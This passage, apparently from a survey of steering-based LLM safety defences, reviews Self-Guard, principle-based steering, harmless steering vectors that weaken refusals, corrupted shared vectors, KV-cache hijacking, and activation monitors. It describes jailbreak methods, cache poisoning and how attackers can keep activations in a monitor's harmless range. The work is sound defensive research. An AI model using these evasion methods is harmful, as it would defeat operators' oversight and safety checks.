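An operator can also steer a model towards safety while it runs, without retraining it. In *Self-Guard*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined steering with a short reminder to be responsible, placed before and after the user's request. They ran about 1,000 harmful requests through the model with and without the reminder, averaged the activations at the last token in each condition, and used the difference as a steering vector. Self-Guard keeps the reminder in the prompt and adds a multiple of this vector to the activations, which in effect strengthens the reminder.

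The table shows tests of Self-Guard on three Qwen3 models with chain-of-thought reasoning switched on. HarmBench contains plain harmful requests, while WildJailbreak and FORTRESS contain adversarial ones. The cells give results with no defence, with the reminder alone and with Self-Guard. The first three columns of results show the percentage of harmful answers. XSTest checks for exaggerated refusals, and a higher score is better.

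| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | XSTest score | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.8 / 12.0 / 4.8 | 44.3 / 16.9 / 12.9 | 52.0 / 24.4 / 17.4 | 0.861 / 0.925 / 0.893 | 65.8 / 67.8 / 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5 / 10.5 / 5.0 | 40.3 / 10.4 / 8.0 | 52.2 / 19.2 / 16.0 | 0.831 / 0.926 / 0.920 | 72.2 / 72.4 / 70.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.0 / 6.8 / 3.0 | 33.1 / 6.3 / 4.8 | 47.2 / 14.4 / 11.2 | 0.871 / 0.931 / 0.910 | 75.6 / 74.2 / 74.2 |

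Self-Guard led to fewer harmful answers than the reminder alone in every comparison in the table, but the reminder accounts for 80–95% of the total reduction. An operator could get that share of the reduction from a prompt, without access to the activations. Steering removed more than half of the remaining harmful answers on HarmBench and about a fifth to a third on the adversarial sets.

Self-Guard had small side effects. It scored slightly lower on XSTest than the reminder alone, though still higher than the undefended models. On AIME, the 4B and 14B models each solved two fewer problems out of 30. Other steering defences can have larger side effects. In the same tests, AlphaSteer lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH from 92.2% to 65.8% and did not reduce its harmful answers on HarmBench.

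Zheng and colleagues attribute the extra benefit of steering to the fact that a model can recognise a risk without acting on it. With the reminder alone, Qwen3-14B nearly always used words such as "harmful" in its CoT but sometimes went on to justify answering anyway. Steering made a refusal more likely immediately after such words. Self-Guard therefore depends on the model recognising the risk, and Zheng and colleagues warn that it may not help models that don't.

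They also tested prompts from GCG and PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request for another. Self-Guard let through at most 5% of the PAIR prompts, compared with 37–53% without a defence. They call both attacks adaptive but also describe them as datasets, so the prompts may have been written without Self-Guard in place. Testing Self-Guard with an attacker trained against it, as in the ACT tests, would show much more about how well it resists adaptive attacks.

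### Steering only when needed

A model can work out harmful details in its CoT and then refuse to answer, but anyone who can read the CoT still gets the details. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, scored the harmfulness of the CoT and the answer for 15 models and found that the CoT was more harmful on average in all of them. The average gap was small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, because most responses were safe throughout.

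They designed a steering method to make both parts safer. It uses 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy. For each principle $k$, they averaged the activations for prompts that had led to safe responses ($\mu_k^{\text{safe}}$) and for those that had led to unsafe ones ($\mu_k^{\text{unsafe}}$). The unit vector $v_k$ points from the unsafe average to the safe one. When a new prompt arrives, the method adds only those vectors for which the activation $h$ is closer to the unsafe average by more than a margin $\delta$:

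$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}\Big[\lVert h - \mu_k^{\text{safe}} \rVert - \lVert h - \mu_k^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert > \delta\Big]\, v_k$$

The table shows how many responses were unsafe before and after steering, for two sets of about 2,000 prompts each. None of the prompts used to build the vectors came from the new sources.

| Model | Familiar sources, CoT | Familiar sources, answer | New sources, CoT | New sources, answer |
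| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

Steering helped in every case but left many unsafe responses. The 7B DeepSeek model still gave unsafe answers to about 17% of prompts from new sources. It kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three general benchmarks, while the other two models lost more. Those benchmarks contain ordinary questions and problems, so they are a weak test of whether steering causes false refusals.

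The choice of vectors seems to matter. When Li and colleagues added all 20 vectors to every prompt, most of the benefit disappeared in the 1.5B model and more than a third of it in the 7B model. However, all the rates from this comparison are multiples of 5%, which suggests that it used only about 20 prompts.

The best version adds the vectors once, at the last layer, as the model finishes reading the prompt. If they are added after that layer's attention heads have run, they can directly change only the first word of the CoT, and any further effect must come through that word. This is plausible, given how strongly the first sentence of the CoT affected compliance in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But nothing would then stop the model from drifting back towards a harmful answer later in the CoT.

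The tests used fixed prompts, including jailbreaks, and did not include an attacker who adapted to the steering. Such an attacker would look for wordings that keep the activation closer to the safe averages, so that the method never adds the relevant vectors.

### Side effects of harmless steering

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, and this can accidentally weaken refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two steering vectors from harmless data. One made a model less likely to refuse harmless requests, and the other made it answer in JSON, a standard data format. The researchers applied the vectors to three older chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. Attackers could send prompts but could not control the steering.

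The compliance vector did the most damage. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but raised the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered from 2% to 38.5%. This is not very surprising, because the vector is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. But a product's developers might not notice the increase in harmful answers if they tested only the harmless requests they wanted the model to answer.

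The JSON vector is a more worrying example because it has no obvious connection with refusal. With it, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 11.5% of harmful requests made without a jailbreak, up from 0%. Under CoP, a jailbreak that combines several persuasion techniques, the rate rose from 77% to 88.75%, compared with 95% for the compliance vector. The increases under two other jailbreaks were two or three requests out of 50, so they could be due to chance.

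Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens of the response. Refusals usually start with words such as "I'm sorry", and the model tends to continue as it started, so a response that begins with an opening bracket is less likely to become a refusal. The study did not include any reasoning models, whose responses begin with a CoT. In those models, a formatting vector might have less effect on refusal or might act at the start of the final answer.

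Some developers may steer reasoning models to shorten the CoT and save money, which is another harmless purpose. The experiments on suppressing reflection described earlier measured token counts and accuracy, so they don't show whether the shorter CoTs also led to fewer refusals.

As a remedy, Xiong and colleagues tried computing the compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful requests. In preliminary results, attacks succeeded less often than with the original vector, and the benefit on harmless requests was similar. They also recommend attacking the steered model before release, and again whenever the vector, its strength or the layers change. This is good advice for defensive vectors too, because a safety test of the unsteered model doesn't cover the steered model that people use.

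### Checking shared vectors

A digital signature can show who published a steering vector and whether anyone has changed it since. Checking signatures would stop an attacker from replacing a trusted publisher's file, but it would not protect users from a malicious publisher. None of the eight steering libraries and formats that Yan, Wang and colleagues audited checks for a signature.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee, a cryptographic certificate that the vector comes from the published texts. Their attack passes this check, just as it passes when users recompute the vector themselves, because both checks verify where the vector came from and not what it does.

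They also tested a defence that changes the vector instead. The user estimates a refusal direction for the model and removes that component from the downloaded vector, just as directional ablation removes it from an activation. This eliminated about 82% of the increase in harmful answers caused by the corruption, without harming the vector's advertised effect. If the same percentage applied to the worst case, where corruption added 51 percentage points, about 9 points would remain. The defence requires only some harmful and harmless prompts and a simple calculation, so users can easily apply it to any vector, whether or not they suspect an attack.

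An attacker who expected this check could aim the corrupted vector at another direction that also weakens refusal. Chat models have several such directions, and removing one leaves the others in place. The check also covers only refusal, so it would not help against the plugin that secretly promotes Nike. A user would have to identify every property worth protecting in advance and repeat the calculation for each.

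### Protecting a shared cache

The right protection for a KV cache depends on how the attacker reaches it. If someone overwrites stored keys and values, as in the attack that turned an espresso guide into an astronomy lesson, an integrity check could detect the change. It would not detect the HIJACKKV attack, in which the server itself computes and stores the wrong values, because those values never change after being stored.

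Comparing the stored values with freshly computed ones would not be a simple solution either. Any change in the preceding text alters a document's keys and values, so harmless entries would also fail the comparison. A server that recomputed everything would also lose the time that the cache saves.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed HIJACKKV, report that two common features of caching systems, partial recomputation and compression, don't stop it. Systems usually recompute 10–20% of the reused values, but the attack remained effective even when the system recomputed half of them. Compression means storing values less precisely or discarding those that seem unimportant. The attack also worked when the system reused less of the cache, finding only a tenth of the matching passages in it.

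Changing what the server reuses is more promising. Prefix reuse, which requires everything before a passage to be identical too, is safe from this attack. It is slower than reusing passages anywhere, because identical openings are much less common than identical passages. An operator who wants to reuse passages anywhere could compute each shared document's values separately, with no user's text in front of it. An attacker's opening could not then affect the stored copy, but the model would still lose some accuracy because the values were computed without context.

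Giving each customer a separate cache would prevent one customer from contaminating another's answers, but would again reduce reuse. Users within the same company could still affect one another. Isolation would also help with a privacy problem that Zhang and colleagues mention, in which someone can infer what other people have asked from a shared cache's response times. vLLM, a widely used serving program, shares caches between users by default, so operators would have to choose isolation.

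Systems that discard a model's reasoning could recompute the stored values from the answer text alone. This weakened the attack by Zhu, Jung and Szyller, but it can't help with a wrong answer in the text itself.

### Monitoring activations

An operator can train a probe to read the activations, rather than change them, and flag requests or responses that look harmful. Xiong and colleagues found that, before steering, a linear probe could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy in every layer they examined. Such a monitor could act before the model generates any text, and it doesn't rely on the CoT being faithful.

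Steering can undermine a monitor that reads the model's activations, even when the steering has a harmless purpose. Xiong and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the activations at one late layer, with a line separating harmful from harmless prompts. The compliance vector moved 61% of harmful prompts to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58%. Such maps distort distances, so these figures don't show how many requests a real monitor would miss. They suggest that an operator who adds a steering vector should retrain the monitor or place it below the layer where the steering starts.

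A monitor below the altered layer would also be harder for an attacker to mislead by steering. But if it read only the prompt, it would miss harm that first appears later, such as when a corrupted vector changes the answer to an innocent question. Monitoring throughout the CoT would cover more cases but would give the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm.

Attackers can evade activation monitors by finding inputs that produce harmful behaviour while keeping the activations within the range the monitor classifies as harmless. This is easier for someone who has the model's weights and can build a similar monitor to test inputs against. Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model has to infer what the monitor detects from which requests the service blocks.

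False alarms limit how an operator can use a monitor. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 95 would be real. Refusing every flagged request would block more than 100 harmless requests for each harmful one, so it is better to use an alarm to trigger a slower and more accurate check.
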